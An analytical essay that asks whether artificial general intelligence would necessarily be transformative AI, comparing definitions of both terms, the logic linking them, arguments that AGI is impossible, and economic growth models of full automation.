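# Would artificial general intelligence necessarily be transformative AI?

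## What "AGI" and "transformative AI" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's and at least as good. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, a distinction also made in *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. The question is whether AGI would have to be transformative, or whether the world could remain much the same decades after people built a machine that matched them at every intellectual task.

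People often use the two terms interchangeably, largely because they care about AGI for its expected effects. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2026 that one of the two main uses of the word is to predict a phase change, after which things will work differently than they do now. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, draws the line at human level for a similar reason. He argues that an AI with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool and makes people more productive, as other tools have. One that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and might bring explosive growth (economic growth about ten times faster than today's) or push humans out of power. This forecast may well be right, but people who start from it easily come to treat it as part of what "AGI" means.

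According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone for transformative AI, because AGI is not a clear threshold and AI's effects depend on how it spreads over the long term.

### Four ways to define AGI

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term "AGI" in the early 2000s to distinguish the machines they hoped for from narrow AI, meaning programs that did one thing, such as filter spam or spot credit card fraud. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Definitions have multiplied since, and most belong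 to one of four families.

The oldest family of definitions is based on range of abilities. In 2016, Wikipedia defined AGI as a machine that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". Taken literally, this excludes any system that lacks even one of those abilities. François Chollet, who designs the ARC-AGI tests, puts more weight on how a system gains abilities, and defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills its training did not cover.

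Other definitions go by level of performance. The standard reference is *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that rates how many tasks a system can do separately from how well it does them. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was very strong but very narrow, while an early language model was general but weak. The paper sorts general systems into five levels. "Emerging" AGI matches unskilled humans, "competent" AGI matches the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and the top level beats everyone. Most people who say "AGI" seem to mean something like the competent level. The DeepMind researchers also hold that a system need not have had any effect on the world to count, as the writer Jasmine Sun notes in *agi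 (disambiguation)*, her jasmi.news essay on the history of the term, so on their view AGI could sit unused in a laboratory.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors tried to define the human benchmark more precisely. They listed ten cognitive capabilities and set the human level at 100%. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, scored 57%. It was close to human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

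A third family of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must do many kinds of work without a person directing each step. Read literally, it also includes physical work, which the DeepMind levels leave out. METR's definition covers only non-physical work, but it is stricter in requiring AI to automate the vast majority of that work at an expert level, including projects that last for months.

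Finally, some definitions are based on economic results. The Information reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to produce $100 billion in profits. Sun points out that Apple earned only about $3 billion less than that in 2024, and Saudi Aramco earned more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a far higher bar of 10% annual growth in the world economy, which is about three times the present rate and has never been seen worldwide.

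The contract gave the definition legal weight for a while. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. A revision in October 2025 tied OpenAI's revenue-share payments to AGI as well and required an expert panel to verify that it had been reached (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI trigger altogether, and the payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. When asked in September whether the company was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's 2026 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

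From here on, unqualified "AGI" means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks humans can, at human level or better. This definition leaves out economic effects. If AGI meant "AI that triples world growth", the claim that AGI would be transformative would be true almost by definition, and so uninformative.

### Why some people say AGI is already here

For a long time the choice between these definitions hardly mattered. Toner argues that it matters now because AI has improved unevenly. Its abilities are "jagged": it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easier, so years may separate the dates on which different definitions are met. If it had improved smoothly, say from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate student, a system that met one definition would have met the others at about the same time. She compares AGI to a cloud that people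 could point at from a distance. Today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Serious people have dated the arrival of AGI to April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met one or two of the ten points on Marcus's own list, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

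Astra's test results, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, give both camps some support. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in an unfamiliar game with no instructions, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on nearly all levels. In that run, the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard rules, which erase that memory after every move, it scored 62.7%. It scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests the automation of multi-step workflows. There is a fair case that Astra is AGI if the term means learning new skills quickly, but a much weaker one under OpenAI's own charter, which is about most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, said the result does not prove AGI because its environments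 are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not.

Toner would prefer that people who expect a phase change name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why it would. This seems to be good advice, because most of the disagreement about AGI's effects is about how AGI would cause them rather than about the label.

### What counts as transformative

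The term "transformative AI" comes from grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining why the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) meant to make AI risk a priority, and he wanted a category that tracked importance and put aside debates over whether machines would think or feel as humans do. His short definition is AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which a development satisfies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

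- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, with no human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to become the widely acknowledged main driver of a change on the agricultural or industrial scale.
- AI systems that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs worldwide as of 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly what it would cost to employ people.
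- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change itself.

Karnofsky did not think that either definition strictly implies the other, though he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. The short definition requires that the change actually happen, but the description about jobs requires only an ability at a certain price. A system could therefore meet that description before anyone had put it to work.

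Karnofsky also meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than AGI. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, and still lack many abilities that people have. Later, on his blog Cold Takes, he described transformative AI more loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives his definition but adds the condition that the change take "a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions did. His 2016 wording has no such condition, so a change of the right size that took two centuries would satisfy it.

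Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most newcomers misunderstood the definition, partly because people often talk of a "4th industrial revolution" and usually mean something much smaller than the change the foundation had in mind. To show the scale of that change, he charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy at birth, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person captures per day, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. All six stay nearly flat for thousands of years, then change sharply soon after 1800.

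*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, an earlier study by Muehlhauser, gives the underlying figures. Average life expectancy may have moved by about five years over the pre-industrial era, and by 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. By comparison, a universal cure for cancer would add under three years to life expectancy in the United States. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of humanity, but it had no lasting effect on any of the trends.

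Much of the data before 1800 is rough. For some measures, Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line to match what historians believe, and his numbers for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also assumes, for convenience, that the industrial revolution caused the change, and says this may be wrong. These problems don't much weaken the comparison of sizes, because the early figures would have to be wrong by a huge margin to hide a second bend like the one after 1800.

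It is harder to say when AI becomes transformative. Muehlhauser notes that the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been nearly guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had appeared. AI might likewise lock in a transformation well before the effects show up in statistics on income or health.

Journalists, consultants and governments use "transformative" for much less than this. To clarify the usage, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) propose three levels of transformative AI in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how large it is). "Narrowly transformative" AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear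 weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it. "Radically transformative" AI could shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's term corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, and "transformative" has that meaning in the rest of this report. The choice of meaning can decide whether AGI would necessarily be transformative, since an AI that did as much for the world as electricity would qualify at their middle level but not under Karnofsky's definition. They also define each level by a technology's potential, reasoning that no one can be sure of its effects in advance, whereas Karnofsky's short definition depends on its actual effects.

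Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected disagreement in both directions. Some people, they wrote, may doubt that even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own, and others may expect an impact of that size well before AI reaches human level. These are disputes about different claims, and it helps to keep three of them apart:

- The implication claim is that if anyone builds AGI, it will be transformative.
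- The necessity claim is that only AGI could be transformative.
- The impossibility equivalence is that "no AGI could transform the world" and "transformative AI is impossible" are true or false together.

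## What follows from the definitions alone

Definitions and logic settle part of the question without evidence about AI. The implication claim is true under some definitions and open under others. The necessity claim has counterexamples that are easy to describe but harder to be sure of. The impossibility equivalence follows from one further premise, which is plausible but fails in some circumstances.

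### When AGI is transformative by definition

Defining AGI by its effects makes it transformative by definition only if those effects are as large as the ones "transformative" refers to. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on is far too low, since Apple has nearly reached it without causing anything like an industrial revolution. Nadella's bar of 10% annual growth in the world economy would be high enough if the growth lasted, but not if it lasted only a year. At that rate, the economy would double about every seven years and be more than a hundred times larger after fifty.

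Defining transformative AI by ability also makes the claim true. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* uses the term for systems that "can outperform humans in all forms of cognitive and physical labor". In that sense, a sufficiently broad AGI is transformative as soon as its developers finish it, even if they never deploy it. The article adds that such systems need not be cheaper than people, though they would have to be to come into wide use.

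The claim that AGI would necessarily be transformative is therefore substantive only when AGI is defined by ability and transformative AI by effect. Those definitions don't settle whether the claim is true, because a system's ability to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks humans can doesn't determine whether anyone will use it, for what, or with what result.

Narayanan and Kapoor think effect-based definitions have a more basic problem. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they discuss the OpenAI charter's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. They agree that an AI that did this would be "unquestionably impactful". But they consider outperforming people at most work "a property of the state of the world" rather than of an AI system, because it depends on how far firms and institutions have reorganised around the technology.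 Testing for it in a laboratory would therefore be "a category error". For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They argue that society should not and will not allow this, so no AI can fill that role, however capable it is.

This objection seems right about testing but too strong about what counts as a property of a system. A poison is lethal even if nobody has swallowed it, because "lethal" describes what would happen if someone did. Similarly, "would outperform most medical researchers if given a laboratory, patients and legal permission" describes a system, as long as the speaker spells out the conditions. Disputes over whether a model "can" do a job are often about conditions that nobody has stated. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that nobody can check the description without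 something close to the real conditions. They argue that developers cannot imitate a messy workplace well enough, so people will learn what AI can do in the economy only by using it there.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that other kinds of definition do much better. Some researchers define AGI by what goes on inside a system, such as whether it understands causes or plans as people do, but these things are hard to observe, and developers keep building systems that pass the proposed tests but lack the inner workings the tests were meant to detect. Others define it by benchmark scores, which encourages developers to raise the scores without making the system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only tell in retrospect whether a system was AGI. That follows if "AGI" has to mean a system with large effects. Someone who defines AGI by ability can call a system AGI before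 its effects appear, but won't know what those effects will be.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman has argued that this gap is narrower than it looks, because the useful definitions of AGI converge near the point where AI's impact rises steeply. If so, definitions based on ability and definitions based on effect refer to roughly the same moment, and the claim that AGI implies transformative AI is close to true even when it isn't part of the definition.

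This has some merit. An AI that does 90% of a job still needs a person for the rest. Most ability-based definitions require AGI to handle the awkward remainder too, which would let it replace the person. The DeepMind levels also give some support. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, notes that the DeepMind researchers expected that reaching the "competent" level might bring rapid social change.

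But Newman's argument depends heavily on the word "useful". If a definition is useful only when it marks the point where impact rises, then the useful definitions converge because Newman's test has removed the others. AI's uneven abilities also count against a single point, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that products able to automate most tasks will arrive at very different times in different sectors. That would produce many smaller rises instead of one steep one. A steep rise might also level off at something like the effect of electricity, well below Karnofsky's bar for transformative AI. Newman's argument makes it more plausible that AGI implies transformative AI, but it is a prediction about how AI will develop, and the definitions alone do not support it.

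### How much the price matters

On one of Karnofsky's two definitions, AGI comes very close to being transformative automatically. Part of his detailed definition describes AI that can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. He wrote that anything that counted as AGI would likely fit this description. In a footnote to his post on Open Philanthropy's website, he said AGI might still miss the definition if it weren't cost-competitive with human workers. He called this "a fairly minor discrepancy" because computing has generally become cheaper fairly quickly.

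An example shows what has to be true for the discrepancy to be minor. Suppose that AGI costs $500 to do an amount of work that a person does in an hour for $50, and that its cost halves every year. After three years the cost is $62.50, and after four it is $31.25. It reaches $50 after about 3.3 years, because a tenfold gap takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings to close. In general:

years to parity = halving time in years × log₂(AGI's cost ÷ human wage)

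The waiting time depends much more on the halving time than on the size of the gap, as the following figures show for a wage of $50 an hour.

| Time for AGI's cost to halve | Years to parity from $500 an hour | Years to parity from $5,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 5 years | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| 10 years | 33.2 | 66.4 |

If the cost of running AGI halves every year, an AGI that starts out a hundred times too expensive becomes affordable only a few years after one that starts out ten times too expensive. If the cost halves only once a decade, even the tenfold gap takes a generation to close. Karnofsky's footnote therefore relies on the cost of running AGI continuing to fall at roughly the historical pace of computing.

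The bet could fail if electricity or chips, for instance, put a floor under the cost. If the floor is $30 an hour and the rest of the cost halves yearly, AGI takes about 4.6 years to match the $50 worker's wage. If the floor is $50 or more, it never does. Even without a floor, an AGI that matches the $50 wage after 3.3 years takes 6.6 years to match a wage of $5. This matters for a definition that refers to full-time jobs worldwide, since many of those jobs pay much less than $50 an hour.

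Other writers treat price as a large obstacle. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) write that performing nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less is "a much higher bar" than achieving expensive superhuman AGI.

AGI may also miss Karnofsky's detailed definition for a reason other than cost. The definition of AGI he quoted covers any *intellectual* task that a person can do, but farming, building, cleaning and nursing also require physical work. An AGI without a robotic body could not do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs at any price. It could still qualify if purely intellectual tasks accounted for over half of the world's wages, but that is not obvious. Good, cheap robots would solve the problem, since an AGI could presumably operate them.

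Price matters less if AGI has its effect through research. Karnofsky's description of AI that does the work of human scientists rightly sets no limit on cost, since a world-changing discovery is worth far more than the work that went into it. But the description requires the resulting technology to become the main driver of a transformation, so a capable AI scientist whose findings were ignored would not meet it.

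### Transformative AI that is not AGI

Conceptually, general intelligence does not seem necessary for a technology to be transformative, because technologies with no intelligence have transformed the world. Convergence Analysis cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's examples of domesticated crops and the steam engine, which helped set off the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Narayanan and Kapoor caution that steam power was not sufficient by itself, or else the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution. That is a reason to look at the conditions around any technology, including AGI, but it does not suggest that a transformative technology has to be general.

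Karnofsky gave several examples of AI that might transform the world by outperforming people in only a few fields. Besides the system that reads papers and designs experiments, he imagined AI that sped up work in a few highly important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. Such a system might work on the technologies he listed as ones that could be transformative in principle: very cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and the ability to understand and modify the human body and brain. He also imagined a dramatic leap in surveillance, as AI removed most of the labour of interpreting large amounts of data, though he said that whether this counted would depend on how it played out.

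These examples are not equally strong. The introductory website AISafety.info describes Karnofsky's later idea of "PASTA", a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. He held that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive effects even if it was not AGI. A defender of the necessity claim can fairly reply that such a system would be nearly general. Scientists decide which problems are worth working on, notice when an instrument has gone wrong, argue with colleagues and raise money. An AI that did all of this unaided would have few human intellectual abilities left to acquire. The example of AI that speeds up one or two fields avoids this reply. But if people did the rest of the work, historians might see the AI as one useful tool among several and not as the main driver of the change.

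A collection of narrow systems is also hard to classify. Convergence Analysis suggests that transformative AI could take the form of very capable narrow systems or sets of AI services, each doing its own kind of task. If the services together covered nearly everything that people do, the result could equally well be described as transformation without AGI or as AGI made up of separate services. The necessity claim is hard to assess unless its defenders say what counts as one system.

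AI could have large effects by being cheap, without reaching human-level ability in any single field. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that an AI with a large enough price advantage need not outperform the people it replaces. He feared that firms would replace competent people with less competent AI on a large scale. Such a change could be broad, and Karnofsky's short definition does not require it to be good.

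These examples, which Karnofsky presented as "illustrative", describe possibilities and do not prove that narrow AI will transform the world, or even that it is likely to. But a possibility is logically enough to refute the necessity claim. Anyone who wants to keep the claim has to recast it as a prediction, for example that every change as large as the industrial revolution needs so many different abilities that only a general system could supply them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that terms such as "human-level AI" direct most of people's concern towards human-like or very general systems, which may partly explain why the necessity claim is popular.

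### Deriving the impossibility equivalence

"No AGI could transform the world" and "transformative AI is impossible" are equivalent only if each follows from the other.

AGI is a kind of AI, so an AGI that transformed the world would by definition be transformative AI. Therefore, if transformative AI is impossible, no AGI could transform the world.

In the other direction, suppose that no AGI could transform the world. Transformative AI might still be possible, because some narrow system might be able to transform it. To rule that out, we need the premise that if any AI could transform the world, some AGI could. It then follows that no AI could transform the world, so transformative AI is impossible.

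The premise is just this half of the equivalence turned round, so the derivation achieves nothing until there is a reason to believe it. The reason is that AGI can do, build or operate whatever the lesser system does:

1. Suppose that people could build a narrow AI that would transform the world, such as a system that designs new materials.
2. To build it, they would have to choose a design, gather data, write code and interpret tests. To use it, they would have to pick problems for it and act on the answers. All of this is intellectual work, apart from some physical work in laboratories and factories.
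3. AGI can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. With the same computers, data, money and helping hands, it could do what the builders and users did.
4. The narrow system would then have the same effects as before, with AGI behind it. So some AGI could transform the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor use chess as a small-scale example. Language models are mediocre at it, but a general model that can search the internet and run code would be superhuman, because it would download a chess engine. A general system can therefore do a task it lacks the skill for if it can get a suitable tool.

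Karnofsky's detailed definition counts AI scientists as transformative when another technology they develop drives the change. Crediting AGI with what its tool achieves may seem odd, but it follows the same rule.

A more serious worry is that the narrow system might match the work of the best few hundred experts in the world, while AGI might only match ordinary people. But the claim "No AGI could transform the world" covers every possible AGI, including those far better than any person, so a single AGI that could do so would make it false. Engineers could even connect the narrow system to an AGI, and the combined system would be general and have every ability of the narrow one.

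That last step is logically sound, though it seems like a trick because the general half of the combination might contribute nothing. It also shows how weak the equivalence is. The equivalence doesn't imply that AGI would cause a transformation, that AGI is more likely than narrow AI to cause one, or that anyone would choose to use AGI for that purpose.

The equivalence can also hold when both of the other claims are false. Suppose a company builds AGI and locks it away, while a narrow system for designing drugs and power plants transforms the world. The implication claim is false because someone built AGI and it changed nothing. The necessity claim is false because narrow AI brought about the transformation. The equivalence still holds because both of its halves are false. "Transformative AI is impossible" is false because it has just happened, and "no AGI could transform the world" is false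 because the locked-up AGI could have designed the same drugs and power plants.

The necessity claim, if true, would be enough to establish the equivalence, because if only AGI could transform the world and no AGI could do so, then nothing built from AI could. The implication claim would not be enough. It covers only what happens if someone builds AGI, so it doesn't tell us what narrow AI could do in a world where nobody can build AGI.

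Whether an argument against transformative AGI also applies to narrow AI depends on the kind of obstacle it describes. If an economist showed that some essential resource is so scarce that no AI, however capable, could raise output by much, then even the best possible AGI could not be transformative and, by the equivalence, neither could narrow AI. An argument that companies will probably be slow to adopt AGI does not extend to narrow AI in this way, because it concerns what AGI would do, not what it could do.

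### If nobody can build AGI

If AGI is impossible, the statement "No AGI could transform the world" is true, but only because there could be no AGI. A narrow AI system might still transform the world.

Some people do hold that AGI is impossible. The most developed case is that of Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith a philosopher, and they themselves compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. They mean that it is mathematically impossible, in the way that there can be no general algorithm for deciding whether a program will ever stop, and not merely that it is beyond present technology. In simplified form, their argument runs as follows:

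1. AGI needs technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system, and the human brain and nervous system are one.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, whose parts depend on each other, and whose behaviour evolves and varies with context. They accept that the laws of physics hold for complex systems, but claim that these laws do not yield usable equations for such systems.

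Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the fourth step in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They borrow a non-ergodic example in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together leave a gambler with 0.9 of the original stake, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round and eventually has almost nothing. They argue that machine learning depends on the assumption that the data a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. If human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, that assumption fails, and success on past data does not guarantee success on future data.

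Critics can reply that, according to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would still require the right equations and the starting state. For a brain, the starting state would cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment around them. Even a perfect copy of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and would not predict an open world.

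This is a reasonable answer to the physicist, but it somewhat weakens their own thesis. They describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI. When they respond to the principle, they defend the weaker view that the models are unobtainable "in practice".

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that they have not proved that no other kind of model could exist. He also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of human cognition. People don't make exact predictions either, and a self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, not provably safe. A simulation, which produces the same results by any method, would be enough for AGI if it fell somewhere within the range of human ability. It would not have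 to be an emulation, which reproduces the method as well.

Rapaport's objection seems strong because it removes the need for the second step, on which all the later steps depend. If engineers can reach human-level performance without copying the brain, the difficulty of modelling the brain would not stop them. *Your Book Review* (2023), published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar conclusion. The brain does much besides produce intelligence, and it is unclear how much of that anyone would need to model.

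The record of AI systems is relevant to the dispute but does not resolve it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores partly reflect test questions that leaked into training data. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a broken test does not show that an ability is missing, but they predict that constantly renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with what was absent from their training.

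GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against that prediction. It is only limited evidence against the main thesis, because they already granted in their book that machines can excel in closed settings with fixed rules. They expect machines to fail at dialogue and social life in an open world.

For the impossibility equivalence, whether Landgrebe and Smith are right matters less than what would follow if they were. They predict that narrow AI will intensify and broaden the "technosphere" that people have been building since the first cities, and extend industrial society in ways nobody has yet conceived. It is unclear whether this would amount to a transformation on Karnofsky's scale, but their mathematics does not rule it out.

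The description at the front of their book goes further and says it is an error to fear that AI could bring "radical changes" in the human social order. That conclusion follows from the impossibility of AGI only if such changes require AGI, which the argument about complex systems does not show. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer similarly objects that software few people understand already steers a growing share of human affairs, and that people could hand over much more to it without building AGI.

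How much this case weakens the equivalence depends on whether AGI is impossible in practice or mathematically. If it is impossible only in the practical sense that Rapaport allows, AGI is still possible in the broadest sense, and the equivalence holds in that sense. The equivalence fails if "could" means "could with anything people will ever manage to build". Rewording the claim as "even if someone built AGI, it could not transform the world" keeps the claim from being empty if the obstacle is practical. If the obstacle is mathematical, there is no sensible way to say what would happen if AGI existed, just as there is none for a round square.

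### Price, law, speed and time

Four other cases challenge the premise even if AGI is possible. In each, the equivalence holds if and only if "could" means the same thing on both sides.

Even if AGI were too expensive for ordinary work and a narrow system were cheap enough to use everywhere, AGI would only need to build the narrow system once. If that took 100,000 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $50 million, compared with $5 million for people at $50 an hour. Paying the difference would not be sensible, but many companies could afford to. The premise fails on grounds of price only if AGI is so expensive that nobody could afford even that one project, for instance because it used more computing power than the world can supply. AGI would then be possible in theory but useless in practice, and a cheap narrow system could do what it could not.

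Governments might ban AGI for fear of losing control of it but still permit narrow systems for medicine, energy or weapons. Narrow AI could then lawfully transform society, while AGI could not. The equivalence still holds if "could" refers to ability, because the banned AGI would still be able to transform society, but it fails if "could" covers only what the law permits. The legal reading is plausible, because people who discuss policy often use "could happen" to mean that something could happen under the rules they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that people can choose how much power to give an AI, whatever its capabilities.

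Speed and scale provide a counterexample only if someone defines AGI as exactly human in speed and number and also denies it the use of tools, which would make it less capable than a person with a computer. The leap in surveillance that Karnofsky imagined, for example, could be a system that watches every camera in a country at once. Its effect comes from the volume of footage, and an AGI that watched at a person's pace could not get through it. But a human-level AGI could build the fast system, as human engineers would. The usual definition also says "human level *or better*", so an AGI that watched every camera itself would still be AGI.

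The most common mistake is probably to read "could" as "would soon". Convergence Analysis warns that transformative AI will not transform society as soon as someone develops it, because people first have to turn it into products and change how they work. Narrow systems and AGI may differ in how long this takes and in when they are first developed. If a narrow system transforms the world in 2040 and nobody builds AGI until 2060, then "no AGI will transform the world by 2050" is true and "no AI will transform the world by 2050" is false, even though both kinds of AI are capable of transforming it.

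Forecasts of AGI and of transformative AI are therefore not interchangeable, even for someone who accepts the equivalence. Karnofsky kept them apart in 2016. He regarded "high-level machine intelligence", the subject of the expert survey he found most useful, as mostly a narrower idea than transformative AI. He seriously doubted all such surveys and gave much more weight to other arguments. His own estimate rested partly on there being many possible routes to transformation, not all of which required replicating most of what the brain does. If he is right, transformative AI may come before AGI. It may also come after, since AGI could go unused or spread slowly. An AGI forecast gives a latest date for transformative AI only if AGI would be transformative and its effects would follow quickly.

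## What growth theory says would happen if machines could do all work

Economists have studied AGI mostly with growth models, which are sets of equations linking an economy's output to its workers, machines and knowledge. They can use these models to work out what would happen if machines could do every kind of work, and how much changes if people still have to do some of it, but not whether people will build AGI or put it to use. In standard models, replacing workers in every task leads to explosive growth, which would easily be transformative. If people still have to do even a few essential tasks, the gain is limited, but the limit can be very high.

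### Workers that money can buy

An economy can use part of its output to make more capital, such as vans, factories and computers, but it can't make more people that way. If a delivery firm doubles its vans but keeps the same drivers, its deliveries less than double, and each extra van adds fewer deliveries than the last. Investment alone therefore can't keep a rich economy growing quickly. AI that could do the drivers' jobs, and everyone else's, would remove this limit. Firms could spend their income on more AI workers as well as more vans, then use the income from the extra output to buy still more of both.

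In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of the research group Epoch AI calculate how fast this loop could run without new technology. If an AI system able to do the work of an average American cost $15,000 to build, an economy that invested a fifth of its output in such systems and in ordinary capital would grow by about 30% a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed $15,000 cost of an AI worker. In their model, a tenfold rise in that cost cuts growth to about a fifth, so the economy would grow by some 6% a year at $150,000 and by little more than 1% at $1.5 million. The $15,000 figure assumes that AI software would be as efficient as the human brain, that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that hardware would cost what it did in 2023. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter by a Yale economist on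 work and growth after AGI, reports other estimates of the brain's computation that are 10 to 1,000 times higher, which would put the cost between $150,000 and $15 million. AGI might need much less computation than a brain, and ten halvings of the hardware price would bring $15 million down to about $15,000. But the first AGI might well be too expensive to set off this loop.

Automated research would add a second loop. An idea differs from a van in that everyone can use it at once, so an economy with twice the inputs and better ideas more than doubles its output. Erdil and Besiroglu use a simple version of the standard model:

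output = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ (research spending)^λ ÷ A^φ

A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can buy, which now includes AI workers. β measures how strongly output responds to K, λ measures how strongly technological progress responds to research spending, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, doubling research spending multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ). Growth therefore keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

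For the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ from earlier work on research productivity. If investment can buy a copy of everything in the economy, including the workers, then doubling the inputs doubles output at a given level of technology, so β is 1. β and λ/φ then add up to 1.32, so doubling all inputs eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The economy then has 2.5 times as much to reinvest, and the next round of growth is bigger. Growth still accelerates if copying is imperfect, as long as β is above 0.68.

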